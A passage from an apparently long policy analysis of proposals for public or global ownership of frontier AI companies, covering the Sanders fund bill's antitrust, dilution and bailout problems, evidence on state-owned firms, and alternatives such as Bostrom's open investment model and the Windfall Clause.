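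In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can slow down and speed up again. The companies race if the danger is low and slow down without outside help if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide progress inside their laboratories, because one can build a large lead before the other notices.

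A common owner might help, since directors who sit on both boards could learn about unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually made the race they modeled more dangerous, but the teams in their model used it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Knowing what a rival is doing seems more useful when companies can respond by slowing down.

### Could the fund cast the same safety vote everywhere?

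In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon supported the idea. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that a lawsuit that month accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which could have harmed paying subscribers.

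AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In November, antitrust specialists were still debating whether existing law allowed genuine safety cooperation (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

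People have reason to suspect the motives of a shared owner that supports a slowdown, because a slowdown can be profitable even when there is no danger. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each plan to spend $10 billion to finish a model six months early, mainly to take customers from each other. An investor in both would save money if neither did, however safe the models were. If that investor voted for a delay, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did so out of caution or greed.

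Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate tries to prevent the fund from coordinating competitors for profit. It would bar the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, the competitive conduct" of those companies. But it would also require the commission and its representatives on every board to promote public safety.

The words "has the effect" mean that good intentions wouldn't be a defence. A lot therefore depends on "competitive conduct", which the bill doesn't define. Companies compete on when they release a model and what it can do, as well as on price, so a court could apply the phrase to many safety limits. It might read common votes on safety more narrowly:

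| The commission votes at every company to... | Is it likely to be legal under the clause? |
|---|---|
| Publish the results of safety tests | Probably, because companies can still compete on price, quality and speed |
| Have outsiders test models before release | Probably, if each company can release its model when the tests are done |
| Withhold any model that can find and exploit serious security flaws | Doubtful, because it removes a product that customers may want |
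| Pause development if the other companies also pause | Probably not, because each company's decision depends on its competitors' |
| Keep prices above a certain level | No |

The conditional pause is probably the most useful of these votes in a race, but also one of the easiest to challenge. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, and that Amodei agreed but doubted anybody could enforce one. An owner with half the votes in each of the American companies might come close to enforcing one, if the law allowed.

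The commission could try to avoid the clause by leaving the decision to its representatives on the companies' boards. The clause restricts how the commission uses its shareholder rights, and a director's vote isn't one of those rights. Each representative could support the same limit without instructions. But the commission would have used its shareholder votes to appoint them, and they would all have the same goals. American Action Forum doubts that anybody could enforce a ban on coordination in these circumstances. Read very strictly, the clause might even forbid the commission from appointing the directors that another part of the bill requires.

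The American Action Forum also points to Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which generally bars a person from being a director of two competing companies. The commission could appoint different people to each board, but those directors could still pass information between companies through the commission.

The bill doesn't say who could enforce the clause, and it sets no penalty for breaking it. Antitrust law might not apply to the commission, which would be part of the Treasury. In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the Postal Service because the service was part of the federal government. The companies would still have to obey antitrust law, and customers could sue them, arguing that the fund's representatives had arranged an illegal agreement between the boards. The bill protects directors from legal challenges for advancing its five goals, but it doesn't clearly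 protect companies from an antitrust claim.

Congress could reduce the uncertainty with a narrow exception that allowed the commission to cast the same vote at every company for a published safety rule, provided the rule had an expiry date and didn't mention prices or divide up customers. Congress could also require an independent safety agency to find first that the danger was real, so that the fund couldn't use safety as an excuse to protect its profits.

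Congress could instead make the safety limit a law, and then nobody would need to decide whether the shareholders had formed a cartel. The government might be reluctant to pass such a law because it owns shares, but a commission that wanted large payments for citizens might be just as reluctant to vote for the limit.

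## Would public ownership weaken investment and management?

Public ownership could also unintentionally slow AI companies down by scaring off investors or worsening management. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would deter innovation and hand China the lead in AI. The worry about investors is well founded for the bill as Sanders wrote it, mainly because of one rule that Congress could easily change.

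### A free share for every new one

Under the bill in the U.S. Senate, a company that had already paid the levy would have to give the fund one free share for every new share it issued, even though the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders calls the levy a "one-time" tax. Without this rule, private owners could shrink the public's half to almost nothing by issuing themselves millions of cheap shares. But the rule makes no exception for new investors who pay full price.

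Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the fund owns half, and the company sells shares to raise another $20 billion. The company is now worth $120 billion, and the fund has to own half of that, or $60 billion. The new investors won't pay $20 billion for less than $20 billion of stock. That leaves the earlier private owners with $40 billion, down from $50 billion.

| Owner | Before the sale | After, with free shares for the fund | After, without them |
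|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $50 billion | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| Earlier private owners | $50 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| New investors | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Half of the new money has gone to the fund at the expense of the earlier private owners. If the company started with a billion shares at $100 each, it would have to sell 250 million at $80 and give the fund another 250 million.

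The private owners would agree to this only if the company could do something very profitable with the money. If it spent the $20 billion on a data centre that turned out to be worth $30 billion, the company would be worth $130 billion. The fund would have $65 billion and the new investors $20 billion, so the earlier private owners would have $45 billion and would still be worse off. They break even only if the data centre is worth $40 billion, twice what it cost. In general, if the fund owns a fraction *s* of the company, a project paid for with new shares must be worth at least

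cost ÷ (1 − *s*)

before the private owners gain from it. They would turn down many projects that would make the country richer, while the fund, which pays nothing, would want almost all of them.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion in November by issuing about 1.42 billion new shares through its stock-market listing and a private sale to seven technology companies. If a public fund had already owned half of Anthropic, the rule would have moved about $59 billion to the fund, or $172 for each American on paper. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, the company's earlier private owners would have lost roughly 8 percent of their holdings. That is a substantial loss, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the sale. The $11 billion OpenAI round that Deutscher reported in November would have cost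 OpenAI's private owners less than 1 percent. The rule is hardest on companies that need a lot of money relative to their value, which are often younger companies.

Five large technology companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They pay for much of this with profits from advertising, shopping and software, without issuing new shares. But the bill would also separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, so Google's AI company could no longer spend profits from Google's search engine. If the separated companies sold shares to cover even a quarter of the $828 billion, about $104 billion would pass from their private owners to the fund.

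Anthropic will probably need more money too. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of contracts for computing power, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. Anthropic held about $122 billion before the listing and roughly $240 billion after it, but it must pay at least $441 billion over the coming years whether or not it uses the computers. The difference has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders.

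Companies would look for ways round the rule, and the simplest is to borrow, because the bill taxes stock and partnership interests but not debt. If the company in the example borrowed its $20 billion, its shares would still be worth $100 billion and the private owners would keep their $50 billion. But a company has to repay a loan on schedule even if it loses its customers, so the rule would push an industry with very uncertain revenue towards a riskier way of paying for its data centres.

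### Paying staff in stock

The rule also applies when employees receive shares from their company, even if the company promised those shares before the bill became law. Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees got an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, or about $6 billion in total. That total was about 46 percent of the company's revenue.

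Because the fund would always get its matching shares, the private owners would bear the whole $6 billion cost but keep only half of any value the employees' work added to the company. If OpenAI paid its staff in cash instead, the fund would bear half the cost. OpenAI could also pay cash bonuses tied to its share price. Both options would avoid the levy but require cash, and UAO gives OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 as roughly $14 billion.

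Many technology companies buy back shares to offset the ones they give to staff. Under the bill, buybacks wouldn't reduce the number of shares a company owed the fund. Suppose the fund and the private owners each hold 100 shares in Lantern, the invented tutoring company. Lantern gives 10 shares to its staff and 10 to the fund, then buys back 10 from private owners. The fund now has 110 of the remaining 210 shares, or about 52 percent. A single year of ordinary staff pay could therefore give the fund a majority of the votes.

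There are two easy ways to fix this. The fund could pay for its new shares, as Norway pays its part of the costs in the oil fields it partly owns. In the example, the fund would put up $10 billion of the $20 billion and nobody would lose anything, but a fund that relies on small dividends wouldn't often have $10 billion. Or Congress could require free shares only when a company issued stock for less than it was worth. The fund's stake in the example would then fall from 50 percent to about 42 percent but still be worth $50 billion. That should satisfy supporters who care mainly about money, though it may not satisfy those who want half the votes.

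### Would it really happen only once?

Even without the matching rule, investors might not invest if they thought the government would impose a second levy. Suppose they want to earn an average of 10 percent a year and believe there is a 10 percent chance each year that Congress will take half of what they own. Their shares would then have to return about 16 percent in a year without a levy (per $100 invested, 0.9 × $116 + 0.1 × $58 ≈ $110). A data centre that would earn 12 percent wouldn't get built, even if the second levy never came.

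A government can't easily remove this fear, because no Congress can bind the next one. The temptation also grows once companies have built their data centres and can't take the money back out. Investors have some recent reasons to be nervous. In May 2026, President Trump said of the government's stake in Intel that he "should have asked for more", according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan's *Will AI become a public utility?* (The Sun Daily, 2026). The column also cites the historian Nicholas Mulder's estimate that governments worldwide have nationalised half a trillion dollars of assets since 2020.

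Supporters reply that a levy on past gains does little damage if people believe it is final, because it can't change investments already made. An investor deciding whether to fund the next data centre would face the same costs and returns as before, and would pay a share price that reflected the public's stake. A founder whose stake in a trillion-dollar company fell from 20 percent to 10 percent would still have plenty of reasons to keep working.

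Britain has tried windfall taxes on both past and future profits. In 1997 a new government took £5.2 billion from privatised utilities, which it thought earlier governments had sold too cheaply. It based the tax on profits the companies had already made and didn't repeat the tax. In 2022 Britain put an extra 25 percent tax on profits from North Sea oil and gas, and said the tax would end by December 2025. By late 2024 the government had raised the rate to 38 percent and moved the end date to 2030, so an oil company that had relied on the first announcement would have badly underestimated its tax.

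The Sanders levy would tax future gains as well as past ones. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, new companies would pay it when they grew large enough, so "one-time" means once per company. For example, an investor might put $10 million into each of ten start-ups. If nine fail and the shares in the tenth end up worth $150 million, the investor makes a total profit of $50 million. If the levy halves the value of those shares, the investor instead loses $25 million. Investors could respond by paying less for shares in start-ups, which would shift part of the cost to founders, but some start-ups would go unfunded. The bill could therefore do less harm to investment in today's largest companies than to investment in their potential competitors.

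A voluntary gift avoids most of this. If OpenAI's owners gave away 5 percent of the company, later investors would know about it before they bought, and no law would entitle the government to more. But the gift has to be truly voluntary. UAO cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's offer was partly meant to secure good relations with the administration, and warns that the practice of giving shares in return for official goodwill could spread to chip makers, drug companies and stock exchanges. If companies come to believe they must give up stock to be left alone, investors will wonder how much the next administration will demand. UAO also says shareholders might benefit, because politicians might find it harder to attack or heavily tax a company the public partly owns.

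### Expecting a rescue

In the 1970s the economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned companies in socialist Hungary hardly ever went bankrupt. When one lost money, the government covered the loss with a subsidy, a tax break or an easy loan. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to keep costs down and more reason to gamble.

Suppose an AI company wants to borrow $10 billion for a training run that has a 40 percent chance of earning $20 billion and a 60 percent chance of earning nothing. The run would earn $8 billion on average, so it isn't worth doing. Even without charging interest, a lender would need $25 billion back when the run succeeded to break even on average (0.4 × $25 billion = $10 billion). The company would have only $20 billion, so nobody would make the loan.

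If lenders think the government will repay them after a failure, they will lend the $10 billion and ask for only $10 billion back. Shareholders then gain $4 billion on average, taxpayers lose $6 billion, and the country is $2 billion poorer.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the plan would give the government a reason to keep AI companies from ever failing. The bill tries to rule out rescues, but its ban covers only "amounts in the Fund", so Congress could use other money, as it did for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both had to tell bond buyers that the US government did not guarantee their bonds, but investors assumed it would rescue the companies anyway and lent to them at low interest rates. In July 2008 Congress gave the Treasury the power to help, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion. The companies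 later paid the Treasury more than that, but nobody could have counted on this in 2008.

The bill also seems to let AI companies lend to one another. The fund's directors on a chip maker's board could therefore support generous credit for a failing customer without using the fund's own money.

The matching rule would also make it harder for private investors to save a company. If a struggling company worth $10 billion raised $10 billion by selling shares, it would be worth $20 billion. The fund and the new investors would each own half, and the earlier private owners would have nothing. The company couldn't raise $15 billion at any share price, because the private half would then be worth $12.5 billion, less than the new investors had put in. It would have to borrow or ask the government for money.

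The public's stake wouldn't always make a rescue more likely. If one AI company failed and its customers moved to competitors, the fund might lose very little, because it would own half of those companies too. The danger is greater if several fail together. Anthropic has contracts with companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, whose data-centre businesses would also be half public. If Anthropic stopped paying them, the fund would lose money on both sides. Voters' annual payments would fall at the same time, and they would probably want Congress to act.

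The government may rescue AI companies even if it never owns a share. It saved General Motors in 2009, when it owned no stake in the company, because so many jobs depended on it. Congress could prepare for a failure by writing a special bankruptcy procedure for AI companies, as it has for banks. The models and data centres would keep running under new owners, and the shareholders, including the fund, would lose their money. Lenders might find such a plan more credible than a promise not to intervene.

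### Managers with too many goals

The Sanders commission and the directors it picked would have to balance five goals, from worker welfare to solvency. That would make financial losses harder to judge than at a company whose only goal was to make money.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom concluded that when an important part of a job is hard to measure, it can be better to pay a flat salary than to reward the part that is easy to measure. If a school pays its teachers for higher test scores, for example, they will tend to spend more time on the test and less on curiosity or good manners, which nobody can score, and a bigger bonus will make them neglect these more.

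Lantern's chief executive might have a spare hour to spend either avoiding layoffs or checking whether the tutor gives lonely children bad advice. The commission can count layoffs every month, but bad advice may not come to light for years, and if the check prevents harm, the commission will have nothing to observe. A chief executive who wants to impress the commission will spend the hour avoiding layoffs. Public safety is one of the strongest reasons for public control of AI, but it is probably the hardest of the five goals to measure.

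Private companies have this problem too, because safety is harder to measure than profit. Some, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, already have several goals because they are public benefit corporations. Public ownership would change which goals managers neglect, and might not make safety any worse.

Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to divide the work. A company could have a safety team with its own budget, no bonus tied to sales or jobs, and the power to delay a release. The team would have one hard job instead of several that compete for its time. Either a private or a public owner could set this up.

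Multiple goals also make it easier to excuse bad management. If an AI company loses $1 billion, its chief executive can tell the commission that $400 million went on protecting jobs and $600 million on cleaner electricity, even if the company actually lost the money by buying the wrong chips. The economist Justin Yifu Lin and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that China kept rescuing its state-owned companies because of this problem. The government had made them keep unneeded workers, so it felt responsible for their losses, but it couldn't tell which losses it had caused.

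The commission would need very good staff to see through such excuses. The bill would cap their pay at about $185,000 a year, an eighth of what the average OpenAI employee got in stock alone. American Action Forum expects politics to affect ordinary business decisions too. It suggests that suppliers might win contracts from AI companies because of their ties to the White House instead of the quality of their products.

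### How state-owned companies have done

Most of the evidence favours private ownership, though by less than it first seems. The economists Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States in 1983. State-owned companies were less profitable and less efficient than similar private ones. Companies owned partly by the state and partly by private investors did no better than fully state-owned ones and sometimes did worse. This mixed ownership is the closest match to the Sanders plan, but the sample had only about two dozen mixed companies. In their later study of large Canadian companies, mixed companies did better than state-owned ones but worse than private ones.

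Kathryn Dewenter and Paul Malatesta also found lower profits at state-owned companies in a comparison of large companies in 1975, 1985 and 1995. These companies had more debt and employed more people relative to their sales. But when Dewenter and Malatesta followed companies that governments had sold, much of the improvement in operating profits came in the three years before the sale. The governments had apparently improved these companies while they still owned them, once they had a reason to.

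Low profits can also make management look worse than it is. Governments often take over companies that are already failing, and they may keep prices low on purpose. A state-owned power company that charges families less than a private one will look worse in these studies.

Nandini Gupta's study of India is more encouraging about mixed ownership. In the 1990s the Indian government sold minority stakes in many of its companies but kept control. Profits, productivity and investment rose afterwards, perhaps because a share price made it harder for managers to hide mistakes. Listed AI companies would still have a share price if the public owned half of them. However, India was selling shares in fully state-owned companies, while the United States would be bringing private companies into public ownership.

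State ownership has worked well in some places. Canada had two large railways, one public and one private. Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen found in 1980 that the public railway had become about as productive as the private one, which they attributed to competition between the two railways. In Singapore, companies linked to the government were worth more in the 1990s than similar private ones, according to James Ang and David Ding. Singapore's state holding company, Temasek, generally leaves business decisions to the companies' managers. Investors may also have expected the government to favour these companies, which would raise their value even if they were no better run.

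These are mostly railways, factories, banks and phone companies, whose products change slowly. There is much less evidence about companies that depend on research. Federico Munari and Maurizio Sobrero studied a few dozen European companies that governments had privatised, and found that after privatisation the companies tended to spend less on research but get more patents for the money. Public owners may therefore be more patient about research but less careful about what it produces.

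Two technology companies show how widely results can vary. In 1987 Taiwan's government provided nearly half the money to start TSMC, which now makes the world's most advanced chips. It hired Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at the American chip maker Texas Instruments, and TSMC had to win its customers from foreign competitors. The government later sold most of its shares. France nationalised the computer maker Bull in 1982 and spent billions of francs keeping it in business over the next dozen years, while it fell further behind American and Japanese companies.

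A fund with half the votes, five goals and a large say in who sits on the board looks more like Bull's owner than TSMC's. If the same fund owned half of each of the American companies, they would still have to compete with Chinese ones, but much less with each other. A donated 5 percent stake with no votes differs from nearly everything in these studies, and there is little reason to think it would change how a company is run.

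AI also changes faster than chips did in 1987 or computers did in 1982. A leading developer often stays ahead for only a few months, so a company could lose its lead if a divided board took three months to approve a large chip order. Such delays might not make AI safer, although some supporters of public ownership would welcome a slower industry. A board that is slow to buy chips may be just as slow to fund safety research, and neither delay would stop the company from releasing a dangerous model it had already built.

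## Which public should own it?

All the leading American plans would pay only Americans. Trump has talked about making the American public partners in the AI companies, which is consistent with paying only Americans. According to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, Sanders argues that AI's wealth must benefit all of humanity because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. His bill, however, gives nothing to the roughly 96 percent of people who live outside the United States.

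His office suggests paying out $350 billion a year. Sharing that among the world's 8.1 billion people would give each of them about $43 a year, compared with about $1,020 if only Americans got it.

The two main arguments for a global claim support different conclusions. The common-inheritance argument is mostly about money. Furendal describes companies collecting text, images and video from across the internet. People everywhere made this material, but they didn't all contribute equally. Roughly half of the web is in English, and more than two billion people don't use the internet. If each country's share depended on what its people had written, those people would get almost nothing.

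The argument from risk applies more equally to everyone, because a pandemic designed with AI could kill a farmer who has never touched a computer. But a $43 cheque wouldn't protect the farmer. People who bear a risk have a claim to some say over it, and a foreign dividend doesn't give them that say.

### The case for a national claim

Supporters of a national fund can reply that governments also helped create the wealth. *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (Byrne, 2026) lists what the British state will contribute to AI, including grid connections, research money, public data and contracts. South Korea's presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, applies the inheritance argument to one country. He wrote that the gains from AI infrastructure rest on an industrial base the whole nation built over half a century (reported in Tom's Hardware, *South Korean official proposes 'citizen dividend'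 payouts from AI windfall*).

In 2005 the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a more general defence of putting fellow citizens first. He argued that people owe each other economic justice when they live under the same state, because it makes laws in their name and forces them to obey. In his view, they owe foreigners help in an emergency, but not an equal share. This argument fits AI rather badly, since American decisions about AI already bind people abroad. In June, for example, the Commerce Department barred foreigners, who had not voted for the officials responsible, from using two of Anthropic's models.

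The most practical reply is that only a state can collect the money. American courts can reach OpenAI's directors and bank accounts, and there is no world government to tax them. That is a good reason for the United States to collect the money, but it doesn't settle who should get it, just as recovering a stolen bicycle doesn't entitle the police to keep it.

Congress could collect the money and share some of it abroad. If a tenth of the $350 billion went to other countries, each American would get about $920 instead of $1,020. The other $35 billion would give the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day about $43 each per year, which is at least two weeks' income for them. But American voters would have to agree to this every year, and foreigners couldn't punish a Congress that stopped.

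### Letting the world buy in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would open ownership to foreigners by selling them shares. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, is about companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. In its fullest form, the model works like this:

1. One or more companies sell shares to people, pension funds and governments all over the world. Even rival states may buy, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country.
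2. The shares come in classes with the same claim on profits and different numbers of votes. Anyone can buy the class with the fewest votes. Only citizens of countries that accept a set of rules for responsible AI can buy the others.
3. The company adopts stricter internal oversight than most large companies have, with more frequent board meetings, for example.
4. The host government, probably the United States, keeps its power to regulate. It can block a product or stop the development of more advanced models until they meet safety standards.
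5. The host government promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or make foreigners sell their shares. The company puts some of its data centres abroad, so that breaking the promise would gain the government less.

The fifth step would rule out the Sanders levy. Bostrom wants these promises because foreigners won't invest much in a company that Congress might take from them. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they also have a personal reason to defend everybody's property rights. But they would also have a reason to oppose expensive safety rules.

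Bostrom compares the model with three others, each of which people have proposed for AI.

| Model | Who would own the project | Bostrom's main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the atomic bomb | One government | It leaves out 95.8 percent of the world's people, needs enormous public funding and could concentrate power |
| CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together | A group of governments | It needs public money, takes a long time to set up and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries |
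| Intelsat, a satellite consortium that governments founded in 1964 | Member states, with votes that depend mostly on how much they invest and use | A treaty takes years, and private investors can't join |

His own model needs no treaty and little public money, and AI companies would resist it less than they would a government takeover. It would also be the easiest to start, because people can already buy shares in several of the companies. Anthropic's listing in November brought it closer. But the federal government has moved away from the promises in the fifth step. It has taken a stake in Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel, and the President wants stakes in AI companies.

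Bostrom accepts that other governments might prefer an organization like Intelsat, partly because the United States would tax an American company's profits before any reached foreign shareholders.

### Who can afford a share?

One objection to letting people buy in is that it favours those with money. Bostrom responds that ownership would be even more unequal worldwide if every American owned an equal part of a national AI project and nobody else owned any. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts the figure for the world's shareholdings at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while the figure for the national project would be about 0.96.

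The comparison is a useful correction to the idea that nationalisation is automatically fairer, but it leaves out how much the result varies by group. The poorest half of the world would own almost nothing either way. Poor Americans would do much better under a national project than under Bostrom's model, and rich Europeans would do much worse.

Buying a share is also different from receiving one. A nurse in Ghana who bought an Anthropic share in November paid $83 for something worth about $83, and will gain only if the company does better than investors expected. Under the Sanders bill, an American would get a claim on the fund without paying for it. If the world's people are owed something for their data, a chance to buy the company's stock at full price doesn't compensate them.

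Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and let those people help decide how to vote the shares. Giving everyone in the world a $10 stake would cost about $81 billion, not much less than investors paid for all the shares in Anthropic's listing.

Votes would be distributed more unequally than money. Bostrom describes shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, numbers he says are only an illustration, and the founders might hold the 1,000-vote shares. If a company had 900 shares with 1 vote, 90 with 10 votes and 10 with 1,000 votes, the owners of those last 10 shares would have 1 percent of the stock but 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or about 85 percent. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but Anthropic's founders already hold a single share that outvotes all the Class A shares combined.

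Even a foreign investor with many votes would depend on the American government. According to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), that government imposed June's limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models apparently at the President's sole discretion. A British pension fund could have owned shares in Anthropic while its own staff were unable to use the company's best model.

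Bostrom proposes a way to give other countries some real power. Each would hold a secret digital key for sending regular messages to the company's American data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the computers needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by staying silent. This would protect foreign owners much better than a promise. It is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to it, especially once the Pentagon relied on the same computers.

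### Promising the money in advance

The Windfall Clause would share AI profits with people who can't buy anything. Researchers at Oxford led by Cullen O'Keefe proposed it in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits to benefit humanity in general if those profits ever became extremely large compared with the world's output.

Suppose a company promises to pay out 1 percent of any annual profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of any profit between 1 and 10 percent of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. Alphabet made about $100 billion in 2024, so it would have paid nothing. A company that made $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or $21 for each person in the world.

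A company can expect to lose little by making the promise, because it will probably never have to keep it. Under the proposal, companies would therefore sign early, before anyone knows who will win. A company might sign to please its employees and the public, or to make a harsher law less likely.

The agreement would be difficult to enforce. The company could spend the profits on new data centres, move them into a subsidiary that never signed, or persuade the charity that receives the money to accept less. A carefully written agreement could prevent some of this by covering subsidiaries and giving several independent organisations the right to sue. But a company that earned more than 1 percent of the world's output might be too powerful for any of them to challenge. Its own government might also want to tax the money first.

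OpenAI has already replaced a promise of this kind. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Any returns above investors' limits would go to the nonprofit. The October 2025 reorganisation replaced the limits with ordinary stock. The nonprofit's own stock and warrant may be worth more than the old promise unless profits become enormous, but enormous profits were the whole reason for the limits. Only American officials could bargain over the change.

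### What Britain could ask for

Britain can hardly debate owning half of OpenAI because it has no comparable company, as the New Statesman pointed out. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, instead proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) describes a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private company make them. Byrne cites a May poll in which 65 percent of the public expected AI's benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 percent expected society to share them fairly.

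Byrne's fund would grow out of Sovereign AI, which The New World describes as a £500 million state fund for British-based AI companies. That is about £7 per person in Britain, so even a tenfold return would be worth only about £70 each. Darling (2026) reports in *Who owns the future?* that more than a third of the companies it backs are American-owned. Much of the gain could therefore go to the United States unless the public takes shares in return for its help.

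Access to the electricity grid may be Britain's best bargaining chip. By July, 315 data-centre projects had applied to connect, and Byrne reports that companies such as Microsoft were being offered connection dates as late as 2033. Suppose the government connected a data centre in 2028 instead, and it made a profit of £100 million a year. Its owner would gain £500 million by 2033 and could easily afford to give the public a tenth of its profits. If all 315 projects went ahead on those terms, each person in Britain would get about £46 a year. But some applications are probably speculative or duplicates, and homes and factories are waiting for connections too.

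A company that owned both the data centre and the AI model could also avoid paying by charging itself so little rent that the British data centre made hardly any profit. A royalty on revenue or electricity would be harder to avoid. Anna Gelderd, another Labour MP, proposes something similar for public data in an article for LabourList (2026). Her National Data Wealth Fund would collect royalties, a share of revenue and sometimes company stock from businesses that profit from the data.

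Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* suggests a bolder plan, in which the largest frontier companies might have to contribute some stock to operate in Britain. A company could leave rather than give up the stock. If Britain provided 3 percent of OpenAI's revenue in March, OpenAI's British sales were running at about $750 million a year. One percent of OpenAI's stock was worth $12.5 billion in November, or more than 16 years of those sales.

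The government has been considering a more modest plan to make data centres invest in nearby communities, according to Collins (2026) in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*. None of these plans would give British people much say over how an American company trains its models.

### South Korea's dividend

South Korea has no equivalent of OpenAI either, but it has Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips for AI. In May 2026 Kim proposed paying citizens a dividend from the AI boom. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026), South Korea's main share index fell as much as 5.1 percent that day, then partly recovered after he explained that the money would come from extra tax revenue rather than a new tax on profits. Samsung was also in a pay dispute with its union, so his proposal may not explain the whole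 fall.

On 8 June, President Lee Jae Myung warned that pressure to redistribute profits could drive out foreign investment (Yi, 2026, *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*). But two days later, in an interview with The Economist, he called for a new mechanism, such as a basic income, to return some of the excess profits to the public (한, 2026, *李대통령 "AI발 초과이익 국민에 돌려주기 위해 기본소득 같은 새 메커니즘 필요"*). By July, his government had chosen to put the extra tax revenue into a fund for chips, data centres, regional industry and help for people in their 20s and 30s (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*).

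The dividend has since come back as the "K-Bonus". Household incomes fell by 2.1 percent after inflation in the third quarter, despite the chip boom, and the ruling party's leader wants to give people some of the extra tax revenue. Kim (2026), in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*, reports that some analysts think the government could use a fifth of the fund's planned spending for next year. That would be about 7.8 trillion won, or 150,000 won (about $114) per person. But budget researcher Rhie Sang-min says the rule they rely on covers only existing programmes, so parliament would have to approve the payments. The opposition calls the idea a bid for votes that future generations would pay for.

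Even $114 is more than an American could have expected in 2026 from a $7 trillion fund if its companies paid out 0.5 percent of their value in dividends. South Korea also didn't need to buy or take any shares. Foreigners own about half of Samsung, but the company pays Korean tax on all the profits it makes in Korea. Most countries can't copy this, because they have no company making that much money from AI.

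### What the Gulf and Singapore have bought

Some governments have already bought stakes in the American frontier AI companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In 2024 a company owned by Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to pay nearly $500 million for Anthropic shares owned by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, though most of the money came from other investors. The same month Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's state fund, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI. That stake became SpaceX stock after the two companies merged.

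| Company | Some of its foreign state investors | Who can outvote them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director |
| Anthropic | GIC, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | The founders, through their single share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Humain, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Elon Musk, with about 82 percent of the votes |

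Humain's $3 billion bought about 0.24 percent of the merged company at the $1.25 trillion value announced at the time. If Humain's shares carry one vote each, it would have about 0.05 percent of the votes. Bostrom notes that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can also block a foreign investor's purchase or limit the investor's votes and access to information.

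Investors can have influence without votes if a company expects to need more of their money. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he wanted Gulf investment to be purely financial. He worried that the prospect of more money later would give Gulf governments "soft power" over the company. Anthropic's listing has made it less dependent on any one investor, but it still has to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts.

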